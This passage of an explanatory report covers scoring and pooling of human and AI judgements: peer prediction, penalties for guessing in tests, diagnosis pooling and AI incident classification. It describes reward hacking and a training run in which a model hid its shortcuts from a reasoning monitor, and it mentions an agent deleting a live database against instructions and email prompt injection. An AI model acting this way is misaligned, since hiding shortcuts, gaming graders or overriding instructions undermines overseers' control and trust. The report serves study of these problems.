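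This worked as long as the only way to agree with little effort was to ignore the questions. With a chatbot, every worker can get answers that vary with the question, also with little effort. Suppose workers must mark each comment in a pool as hateful or not, and the AI marks half of them as hateful. Honest workers mark as hateful 60% of the comments that the AI marked as hateful and 40% of the others, and two honest workers agree on 80% of shared comments in each half. Workers who copy the AI all give the same answers. The middle column below shows the ordinary score.

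| Pair of workers | All comments | Comments the AI called hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28 |
| One honest, one copying | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 |
| Both copying | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |

Under the ordinary score, a worker who copies while everyone else works honestly gets 0.10 instead of 0.30. But if everyone copies, each worker gets 0.50, which is more than if everyone worked honestly.

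### Holding the AI's answer fixed

Zhang and colleagues fix this by making comparisons only among questions to which the AI gave the same answer.

1. The requester gets an AI to answer the questions, or a sample of them, and groups the questions by its answer.
2. Within a group, the requester takes a question that the worker answered and picks at random a second worker who answered it too. If their answers agree, the first worker gains a point.
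3. The requester then picks another question from the same group that the second worker answered. If the first worker's answer to the original question agrees with the second worker's answer to this one, the first worker loses a point.
4. The requester repeats this over many questions, averages the points within each group, and weights each group by how common that AI answer is.

The right-hand column of the table shows the scores among comments that got the same AI answer. Two honest workers each say "yes" 60% of the time, so on different comments they agree by luck 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 of the time. On shared comments they agree 0.80 of the time, so each scores 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. A copier says "yes" to every comment in the group and so matches an honest worker 60% of the time on both shared and different comments, which gives the copier a score of 0. Two copiers also score 0, because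 they always agree on both kinds. The scores are the same for comments that the AI called harmless, where the rates of "yes" and "no" are swapped.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two different answers can count as agreement. The requester first uses the data to find which pairs of answers appear on the same question more often than they would by chance, given how common each answer is overall, and counts those pairs as agreement. On a five-point scale, for example, a 3 and a 4 might count.

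### What the method assumes and what it misses

The score rewards people only for what they know beyond the AI, so it can fall as the AI improves, even if people work just as hard and honestly. The honest workers in the example behave like people who are right about 89% of the time, alongside an AI that is right about 63% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rose to 90% and the workers stayed the same, their score would fall from 0.28 to 0.11, and at 99% it would be about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues restrict their claims to tasks where human judgement remains the standard, such as people's own preferences. In other tasks, a low score may only mean that the AI already knew what the workers reported.

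The method also assumes that the questions are drawn independently from one pool, that workers are broadly alike, and that an honest worker's answer is related to the AI's only because both depend on the correct answer. A worker who glances at the AI's suggestion before making a sincere judgement breaks the last assumption.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the requester's AI answers resemble the ones cheats copy. In the example the match is perfect, but real chatbots vary from one run to the next, and a worker may use a different model from the requester. To rule out every kind of cheating, they need the strong condition that, given the requester's AI answer, a cheat's AI answer carries almost no further information about the truth or about other cheats' answers. To rule out simple cheating, they need only that honest workers' answers remain more closely related to each other than AI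 answers are to each other or to honest answers.

They checked both conditions with five language models on two collections of human labels. In one, workers had marked 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, ordinary labellers and experts had compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. The strong condition failed because even two separate runs of the same model stayed related after accounting for a third run. The weaker condition generally held when the requester and the cheat used the same model, so a requester who guesses the wrong model has less protection. On one set of labels, GPT-4's answers were more closely related to experts' answers than two experts' answers were to each other, but this reversed after accounting for another GPT-4 answer.

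The method can therefore catch workers who copy the AI, or who do some questions properly and copy or guess the rest. It may miss a worker who makes an honest judgement on every question and then blends it with the AI's, for instance by answering "yes" if either answer is "yes". Zhang and colleagues prove that blending can sometimes earn a worker more than honest reporting. In some cases the gain is at least 8d², where d measures the relation between two workers' AI answers that the requester's AI fails to capture. When d is 0.1, that is a gain of at least 0.08. They consider this strategy too elaborate for ordinary low-effort cheats, which may be right, but a conscientious worker who consults the AI and lets it decide close calls does much the same thing, probably quite often.

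To test how well the score detects simple cheating, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the original workers with simulated cheats that either submitted GPT-4's answers, answered at random, or gave the most common answer 90% of the time. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original worker outscores a randomly chosen cheat, so 0.50 is no better than chance. The first figure in each cell is the average over many simulated crowds, and the second is the 10th percentile.

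| Task | Ordinary peer prediction | Holding the AI's answer fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.81 |
| Offensive comments | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.91 |
| Toxic comments | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.91 / 0.87 |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 0.70 / 0.43 | 0.85 / 0.77 |

The gain was tiny for comments and large for comparing chatbot answers, where the ordinary method sometimes did worse than chance. The requester nearly always needed AI answers for only a sample of half the questions to beat the ordinary method.

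These tests count every original worker as honest, although Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarising task. Nobody's pay depended on the score, so workers had no reason to look for ways around it. Some original workers also scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they were given difficult questions. On this evidence, the score looks useful for judging a batch of labels but risky as grounds for refusing to pay an individual.

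### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of AI models have an answer key, but they can still reward bad reports. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame right-or-wrong grading for part of models' tendency to state falsehoods confidently. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. A model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits what it doesn't know, so developers who choose models by their test scores will choose the one that guesses.

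The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty for errors, tied to a confidence threshold t. A correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

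Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one guesses and gets 4 right, while the other answers "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong grading, the guessing model scores 64 and the other scores 60. With a threshold of 75%, each error loses three points, so the guessing model's 36 errors lower its score from 64 to −44, while the other model still scores 60.

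In a human-AI combination, a question can go to a person when the AI says "I don't know", so the confidence threshold for answering depends on the costs of a wrong answer and of asking someone. If a wrong answer costs £50 and asking a reliable person costs £5, the AI should answer only when its chance of error is below 10%, which means a threshold of 90%. This rule provides less information than a Brier score, because it shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold. But it works with ordinary written answers, and test designers can include the threshold in the instructions.

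### Scoring models by each other's answers

Answer keys are scarce for questions that are too hard for the people setting them. Developers often use a second model as a judge instead, but a strong model can fool a weaker judge. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tried peer prediction as an alternative in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

Several models answer the same question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, which the researchers call the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer the expert has just read earns

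log P(other answer, after reading) − log P(other answer, before reading).

A report's score is the natural logarithm of the expert's probability after reading it divided by the probability before. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is about −0.69. The expert's probabilities also receive a logarithmic score, so reporting them truthfully gives the expert its highest expected score. Every model takes a turn in each role.

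The method depends on the fact that someone who solves a tricky problem can often see where others will go wrong, while someone who gets it wrong is little help in predicting the right answer. The expert only has to notice which answers make the others easier to predict, so it doesn't need to know the right answer itself.

Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer whichever had the higher peer prediction score. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the result. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had 135 million parameters, about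 a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as a conventional judge worked less well.

They also compared how well the two approaches tell honest models from deceptive ones. Conventional judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction did better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert. It takes more processor time, at 20 to 80 hours for 37,000 questions with small models, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge.

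The mathematical guarantee is only that no model gains by lying on its own while the others are honest, provided that they all start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues show that a large and varied pool of models can approximately replace these shared beliefs, but they leave collusion as an open problem. Their score also lacks the step that Zhang and colleagues added to handle low-effort answers that everyone can copy, so models that share a misconception may earn points by repeating it. The models in the experiments date from around 2024, and their deception came from prompts or deliberate training, which may be easier to undo than deception that a model picks up by itself.

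That risk is more direct in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), in which models improve without outside answers. Several models respond in turn, and the last response is the group's combined answer. Further training then weights each earlier response by how much it helps predict that answer. This makes sense if the group is usually more accurate than its members. But when the group is wrong, training gives more weight to the responses that led to the wrong answer.

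### Grading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out how a model reached its result. This reasoning is a kind of report, and rewards can distort it too. In October 2026, Google described a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning, and looked at how this affected the model's shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good grade without doing the task as intended.

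Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the web forum LessWrong, describes a small training run that did not produce a released model. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone monitoring the reasoning for these terms would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer. Yet signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

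If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth, far less than the change in the vocabulary used to describe them.

Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grading, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, and it may vary between companies. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could make it easier for them to leave things out.

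A developer can avoid this pressure by grading only the finished work. Mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning then doesn't lower the model's score, but the grader can penalise only the shortcuts it recognises.

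## Using a common classification to combine human and AI answers

The pooling and scoring rules described so far work only if it is obvious when two answers agree. It is obvious for numbers and yes-or-no labels, but many professional judgements are written as free text. If three people look at the same patient and write "pulmonary embolism", "PE" and "blood clot in the lung", a program that compares text will count three different answers with one vote each. Someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing before the votes can be counted.

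Researchers have worked on this problem most fully in medical diagnosis, where they first matched answers by hand. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx), an online platform where doctors and medical students practise on written cases. One reviewer decided which answers matched the diagnosis of the case's author. This takes judgement, and two reviewers may disagree, for example, on whether "hyperparathyroidism" and "adenoma parathyroid" both count as correct for the same patient. In trial runs, two reviewers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was higher in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), where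 three reviewers marking doctors' diagnoses reached about 0.90 on a similar measure.

Matching by hand is slow. Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* that the reviewer had merged different wordings of the correct diagnosis but not of the wrong ones. This split the votes for wrong answers and gave the correct answer an unfair advantage. The method also can't help with a real patient, because the reviewer has to know the correct diagnosis in advance.

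### From free text to a ranked list

Kurvers and colleagues replaced the reviewer with SNOMED CT, a standard medical terminology that gives each concept an identification number and a list of synonyms. The March 2023 version has more than 360,000 concepts, including over 83,000 disorders. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) then extended the method to language models.

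1. It cleans the text. It changes British spellings to American ones and plurals to singulars, removes words such as "of" and "the", and identifies acronyms.
2. It looks for a SNOMED CT name or synonym that contains exactly the same words. "OSA" and "obstructive sleep apnea" lead to one concept, while "sleep apnea" leads to another. If the text fits several concepts, the program prefers disorders. "Kaposi's sarcoma", for instance, names both a disease and a type of abnormal tissue.
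3. If there is no exact match, a small language model trained on medical text turns the answer into an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. The program picks the SNOMED CT entry whose embedding is closest, which is how "HIV disease" reaches "HIV infection".
4. It gives each diagnosis a score of 1/r, where r is its position on the list. A first choice scores 1, a second choice 1/2 and a third choice 1/3.
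5. It multiplies these scores by a weight for each source, adds up the scores for each concept and ranks the concepts by their totals.

If source j has weight w(j) and puts diagnosis d in position r(j, d), the total for d is

score(d) = Σ w(j) / r(j, d),

where the sum covers every source that listed d.

Exact matching found a concept for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models', and embeddings were used for the rest. The physicians' answers probably matched more often because the platform suggested standard medical terms as they typed. In the 2023 version, Kurvers and colleagues discarded answers without an exact match. Doing that here would have discarded a larger share of the models' votes than of the physicians', purely because of how the answers were worded.

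Suppose a physician with a weight of 0.8 lists pulmonary embolism and then pneumonia. Model A, with a weight of 1.0, lists pneumonia and then "PE". Model B, with a weight of 0.9, lists heart failure and then pulmonary embolism.

| Diagnosis | Physician | Model A | Model B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.75 |
| Pneumonia | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Heart failure | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

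Embolism wins by 1.75 to 1.40, although only the physician put it first. If the program fails to recognise the abbreviation "PE", embolism loses Model A's half point and pneumonia wins by 1.40 to 1.25, even though the medical opinions are the same.

Zöller and colleagues calculated the weights from cases with known answers. Every source starts with a weight of 1. When it gets a case right, its weight grows by the share of the group that got the case wrong. In a group of three, a source gains 2/3 if it alone was right, 1/3 if one other source was also right, and nothing if all three were. The rule therefore favours sources that are right when others are wrong. All physicians shared one weight, because many of them had diagnosed only a case or two. (Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so the weights in the example could equally be 8, 10 and 9.)

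### What pooling achieved

Kurvers and colleagues tested their program on 1,333 cases, each with answers from ten users. The top three diagnoses included the correct one 46% of the time for a single user and 76% for a pool of ten. Giving the diagnosis a user ranked r-th a score of 1/r² worked about as well as 1/r. Counting every listed diagnosis equally generally did worse, because people's first choices were much more likely to be right than their later ones.

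Barnett and colleagues started from the same 1,572 cases and reported much higher accuracy, 62.5% for one user and 85.6% for nine. They accepted any diagnosis the case's author had listed, and a human reviewer could accept wordings that the program would miss. Kurvers and colleagues also dropped 239 cases whose correct diagnosis had no exact match in SNOMED CT. These choices changed a single user's measured accuracy by about 16 percentage points, more than half the gain from pooling ten people. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to compare between studies that match answers differently.

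The 2025 study used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians, most of whom were still in training. Zöller and colleagues gave the same cases to five language models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B) and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses in order. They then formed groups by computer of up to five physicians, with or without models, for the 1,928 cases that enough physicians had diagnosed. They chose the weights and the wording of the prompts on a fifth of the cases and tested the groups on the rest, repeating this 50 times with different splits.

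Groups that mixed physicians and models did best. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and a pool of all five was more accurate than 85% of physicians. Adding one physician still raised the accuracy of every model. A pair of one physician and one model did better than either alone, which is synergy in the sense used here. For a group of physicians, adding either of the two best models helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little.

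A weaker physician can improve a stronger model because the two often miss different cases. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a single physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, usually as the first choice, and a pool of five physicians named it 55% to 65% of the time.

Their errors still overlapped a good deal. Physicians named the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so the cases that a model missed were harder than average for them too. The published percentages imply that a physician supplied a diagnosis the best model had missed in about 10% of all cases, and that both missed it in about 24%. Pooling also benefited because, when a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom put the same wrong diagnosis first. Two models did so more often.

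The scoring rule limits what one physician can do with these differences. Suppose a physician with a weight of 0.8 is paired with a model with a weight of 1.0, and neither lists the other's first choice. The physician's first choice scores 0.8, which puts it on the shortlist between the model's first choice, with 1.0, and its second, with 0.5. If the model does list the physician's first choice, in position r, that diagnosis scores 0.8 + 1/r, which is more than 1.0 when r is 4 or less. A single physician can therefore change the leading diagnosis only by favouring a diagnosis the model already listed. Two physicians who agree can overrule the model, since their first choice scores 1.6.

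The groups were simulated. The physicians saw neither each other's answers nor the models', and nobody had to act on the pooled list. The results show how much useful information the separate answers contained, but a hospital might use less of it, for example if its doctors ignored the list. Editors had also selected the cases partly for their teaching value, which may have left out both routine and very difficult ones. Zöller and colleagues think the gains they found are probably an upper bound on what clinics could expect.

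The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the models always gave five diagnoses while a physician could give as few as one. When a group was scored as correct for having the right diagnosis anywhere in its top five, adding a model may have helped partly by making the list longer.

### Wrong matches and missing categories

When the program fails to match an answer, the diagnosis loses that source's points. A wrong match can change the margin between two diagnoses by twice as much, because the points may go to a rival. In the example, filing Model A's "PE" under pneumonia would raise pneumonia to 1.90 and lower embolism to 1.25. The program would more plausibly misread "PE" as pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The half point would go to a fourth diagnosis, and pneumonia would win by 1.40 to 1.25.

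Occasional mistakes of this kind are noise and will rarely change the winner in a large group. Repeated mistakes are more dangerous. If one model always writes "PE" and the program never recognises it, embolism loses points in every case given to that model, and adding more copies of the model won't help. The counting then creates a systematic error even if every source is unbiased.

It is hard to tell how often the embeddings chose the wrong concept. Zöller and colleagues tested them on the answers that already had exact matches, and the two methods agreed 99.4% of the time. This was an easy test because each of those answers shared all its words with a SNOMED CT name or synonym, so the closest embedding was almost certain to be the right one. Embeddings were needed only for the 16% of physicians' answers and 22% of models' answers that had no exact match. Having doctors review a random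 sample of those answers would be a better check.

Categories can also be too fine. Suppose five doctors each give one diagnosis. Two write "narcolepsy", and the other three write "sleep apnea", "obstructive sleep apnea" and "central sleep apnea". Narcolepsy wins with two votes, although three doctors suspect some form of sleep apnea. Merging the three answers would fix the count but hide a distinction that affects treatment.

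SNOMED CT records which concepts are broader or narrower versions of others, so a program could in principle share votes between related concepts. Kurvers and colleagues changed only the scoring, also counting a group as correct if its answer was one step broader or narrower than the right concept. Accuracy rose substantially for groups of every size, which means many answers previously marked wrong were close to the right one. Whether a close answer is good enough depends on whether it would lead to the same treatment, which neither study measured.

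A missing category is worse, because the correct answer then cannot be recorded. In the 2023 study, more than 13% of users' diagnoses had no exact match. The study also dropped the 239 cases whose correct answer the program could not place in a category, so it tested the program only on cases that fit its classification. Embeddings avoid these losses, but they always find a closest concept, even for a disease that SNOMED CT does not contain. If several doctors recognised a new disease in its first weeks, the program would file their answers under older diseases, and the ranked list would not show that this had happened. A designer could set a minimum similarity and send any answer below it to a person.

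Kurvers and colleagues suggest asking people from the start to choose their answers from a single classification, which would make the answers much easier to combine but might discourage some people from contributing. If the classification is incomplete, they would let users propose new concepts and ask other users to verify them.

### Whether physicians still add accuracy to current models

All five models in the 2025 study are now well out of date, and newer ones miss fewer diagnoses that a physician could add. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. It tested eight physicians, four general models and Doctorina, a medical AI product, on 150 invented consultations in Polish. Most of the researchers work for the company behind Doctorina, so its score deserves some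 caution.

The physicians' first diagnosis was correct 57% of the time. The four general models scored 67% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 71% (GPT-5.6), 74% (Claude Opus 5) and 79% (Kimi K3), and Doctorina scored 82%. All five AI systems were wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician who answered was wrong too. So there was only one case out of 150 in which a physician's first diagnosis was right and all the AI systems were wrong. Another model could often provide the second opinion instead. At least one of the general models was right in 19 of the 27 cases that Doctorina got wrong.

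This is evidence against the idea that physicians will keep catching diagnoses that models miss, but it isn't conclusive. Each case had answers from only one or two physicians, and five AI systems together naturally miss fewer diagnoses than the single models in the 2025 comparison. In 72 of the 150 cases, some of the AI systems were right and others were wrong, so a physician's vote could still help choose between their answers. Nkansah and colleagues did not pool the answers, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

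Experience may also matter. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026) compared three language models with two doctors on prenatal diagnosis. The mid-career attending physician scored 80%, below all three models, while the chief physician outscored them, especially on questions that needed more reasoning. With only one doctor at each level, this is very weak evidence, but it does suggest that giving all physicians' votes the same weight could waste the most valuable ones.

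On the present evidence, an average physician probably adds little to a pool of several current models on written cases. This may not hold for real patients, whose symptoms someone first has to notice and describe. A hospital could find out whether its own doctors add anything by recording their answers and a model's separately on the same cases and counting who was right. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, know of no published count of this kind from a hospital or clinic using its own cases.

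### Collecting the answers separately

Language models can read free text, so one could compare the human and AI answers and write a summary without a common classification. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 70 doctors. A version of GPT-4 assessed each case, compared its assessment with the doctor's and described where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results and 90% according to its abstract. The combination therefore did better than doctors without the AI (augmentation) but no better than the AI alone, so it did not achieve synergy.

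The AI's opinion was also less independent than it looked. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but it received both together. Amoei and colleagues report from the published version of the trial that, in 58 sampled cases, the AI repeated every diagnosis on the doctor's list 48% of the time when it answered second. When it answered first, its list included all of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time.

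Copying like this would distort a count based on 1/r by including the same opinion twice. If Model A in the earlier example had copied the physician's list, its full point would have gone to embolism.

Newer models do this too, though some resist it well. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's list of diagnoses. When the models didn't see the list, their answers shared at least three diagnoses with it 65.8% of the time. When they saw an expert's list, this rose to 93.5%, although the instructions still asked for the model's own analysis.

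When the list left out the correct diagnosis, models became 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it, on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and about zero for Gemini 3 Pro. An expert's list made models 20.4 points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, but it contained that diagnosis, so a model could improve by copying it. Anyone pooling answers should therefore collect them all before showing any source what the others wrote.

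### Carrying the method to climate adaptation

The 2025 study was part of HACID, an EU-funded project that also tried to apply the method to climate adaptation. A transport operator might ask how often temperatures in London will exceed 40°C over the next 25 years and whether its trains need new cooling systems. Organisations such as Britain's Met Office advise on such questions, but the relevant knowledge is spread among many experts and datasets.

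Nesta's *Designing new tools to support climate adaptation with the Met Office* describes the planned procedure. An adviser posts a question, such as which source is most authoritative on extreme rainfall in the UK from 2025 to 2050. Experts recommend sources and explain how to analyse them. A program then combines their recommendations into a ranked list, and the adviser makes the final choice.

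Climate services had no equivalent of SNOMED CT, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, so the project had to design a classification with climate experts. *The Climate Change Knowledge Graph* (Ceriani, Ciroku and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, a network of about 14 million linked statements about climate models, simulations, variables and datasets. It links general terms to more specific ones, so the highest air temperature near the ground, for instance, counts as a kind of air temperature. Shared definitions matter when people from different fields work together. For example, climate scientists use "downscaling" to mean increasing the resolution of data, which image-processing specialists would call upscaling.

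Ceriani and colleagues tested the network by checking that it could answer practical queries, such as a request for all simulations that use a given emissions scenario and include surface temperature at a resolution finer than 0.2 degrees. This shows that the classification can be used to describe and find the data. The medical researchers could test more than this because they had a correct diagnosis for each case, which they used to learn the weights and measure accuracy.

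Nesta's *HACID human and artificial collective intelligence for decision making* acknowledges that climate adaptation often has no single right answer. Forecasts for 2050 also can't be checked for decades. The planned procedure instead uses the adviser's ratings of the result, for example for its depth or novelty, to improve the program. The program could then learn which recommendations advisers like, and these may not be the most accurate.

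The project's own summary, CORDIS's *Hybrid collective intelligence*, reports a measured synergy between people and AI in medicine. For climate services, it describes the knowledge graph and generative AI tools that help scientists plan how to retrieve the information they need, but it does not compare pooled recommendations with those of a single expert.

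## Building a classification that people and AI apply consistently

Researchers could borrow SNOMED CT to classify diagnoses, but many other judgements have no agreed list of categories yet. For example, public databases, companies and governments all collect reports of AI incidents, which are roughly events where an AI system causes harm or nearly does, but they sort them in different ways. Some now use language models to sort the reports, which works only if the models and people apply the categories in the same way.

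### Drafting, testing and rewriting the rules

Teams usually build a classification by repeatedly writing rules, testing them on real cases and rewriting the ones that fail. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) describe in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* how they did this for 156 serious failures in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers.

1. They drafted four categories of cause (infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the models, and operations) and a rulebook listing what belongs in each.
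2. Two people separately labelled about a fifth of the incidents.
3. The team compared the labels, settled the differences and rewrote the rules.
4. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each.
5. To test the new rules, the team picked 31 of these incidents at random and labelled them again without using the first labels. About 90% matched.
6. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

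A test of agreement is informative only if people label separately. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, had a second person check all 487 records in their catalogue of failures and security flaws in AI agents. That person could see the existing labels and might simply have accepted them, so the researchers gave no agreement figure.

Rules also have to settle hard cases in advance. When a failure at Microsoft had several causes, the engineers chose whichever was listed first in the incident summary. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but the first cause listed may not be the most important.

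### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can be misleading when one category is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. The top line is the same kind of subtraction that peer prediction uses. Dividing by 1 − Pₑ makes perfect agreement equal 1.

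Suppose two raters each label 90 of 100 incidents "serious" and 10 "minor", and they agree on 80. They must have agreed on 80 serious incidents and no minor ones, because each rater called serious the 10 incidents that the other called minor. Raters who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree, on average, on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the incidents. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, which is worse than chance. If each rater had called half the incidents serious and they still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60.

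The Microsoft team's kappa was 0.89. Under a widely used convention, anything above 0.80 counts as "almost perfect" agreement, but with only 31 incidents the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 1.00.

The overall figure can also be good when one category is applied inconsistently. Suppose two people check 300 records for a rare label and each gives it to six, but only one record gets it from both. They agree on 290 of the 300 records, or 97%, because they both leave the label off nearly everything, yet kappa for that label is only 0.15. Designers should therefore calculate kappa for each category, especially where the rare cases are the dangerous ones.

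### Causes and harms

Suppose an AI assistant follows instructions hidden in an email and sends a user's private files to a stranger. Different schemes could correctly classify this incident by its cause, as "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in material an AI reads), or by its harm, as "loss of privacy".

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the main schemes that classify causes from those that classify harms. One cause scheme records a system's goal, its technology and the technical reason it failed. Another, from MIT, records whether a person or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and when it happened. Among the harm schemes, one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. Engineers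 need to know what caused an incident to prevent a repeat, while regulators may first want to know who was hurt. Sidhu and colleagues see no problem with a database using several schemes, since the schemes serve different purposes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, uses several, although it has not applied any of them to all its records.

Causes are harder to classify consistently because several usually combine, and public reports often leave out the evidence needed to separate them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose three kinds of cause: how developers built the system, the context in which it worked, and errors in how the agent understood or carried out its task. They acknowledge that these overlap. For example, a badly chosen reward in training is part of the system but also expresses the task. They advise using whichever category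 best helps to find a remedy. This is sensible for one investigator, but two investigators with different remedies in mind may classify the same cause differently.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) avoids the choice by covering causes and harms in separate questions. The OECD collected 88 possible questions from four existing schemes and kept 29. Ten appeared in at least three schemes, and the other 19 filled gaps. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The severity scale runs from "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm, to "disaster".

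The date, the country, the name of the AI system and its developer are optional. This makes reporting easier, but without these details it can be hard to tell whether two reports describe the same event.

### One incident or many

Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. If it had told a thousand customers the same thing, the airline would have had one fault to fix but a thousand people to compensate. Sidhu and colleagues include how to count such repeats in their list of unsolved problems.

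Kumar and colleagues set explicit rules for what counts as one record in their registry. Several reports of one event become one record, and so does an attack campaign with many victims. A security flaw and a later attack that exploits it become two records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question about harm. These rules reduced 602 candidates to 487 records. They make the total less likely to rise just because an event attracts more publicity, but a record with one victim counts as much as a record with thousands. A designer who needs to track both faults and victims can keep one record per fault and store the number of people affected in a separate field.

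The registry also separates harm that happened from harm that someone showed was possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, but no customer is known to have been harmed. Only the Replit case counts as realised harm. Of the registry's 487 records, 184 (38%) are cases of realised harm, but this share mostly reflects how the failures came to light. Researchers' demonstrations and reports of security flaws supplied 285 of the records, and only five of those involved realised harm. Leaving those 285 records out would raise the share to 89%, even though the AI agents would be no more dangerous.

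### What developers have to report

When a law defines an incident, the category determines who must report what, and how soon. The table compares the European Union's rules, as Sidhu and colleagues summarise them, with two American state laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

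| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
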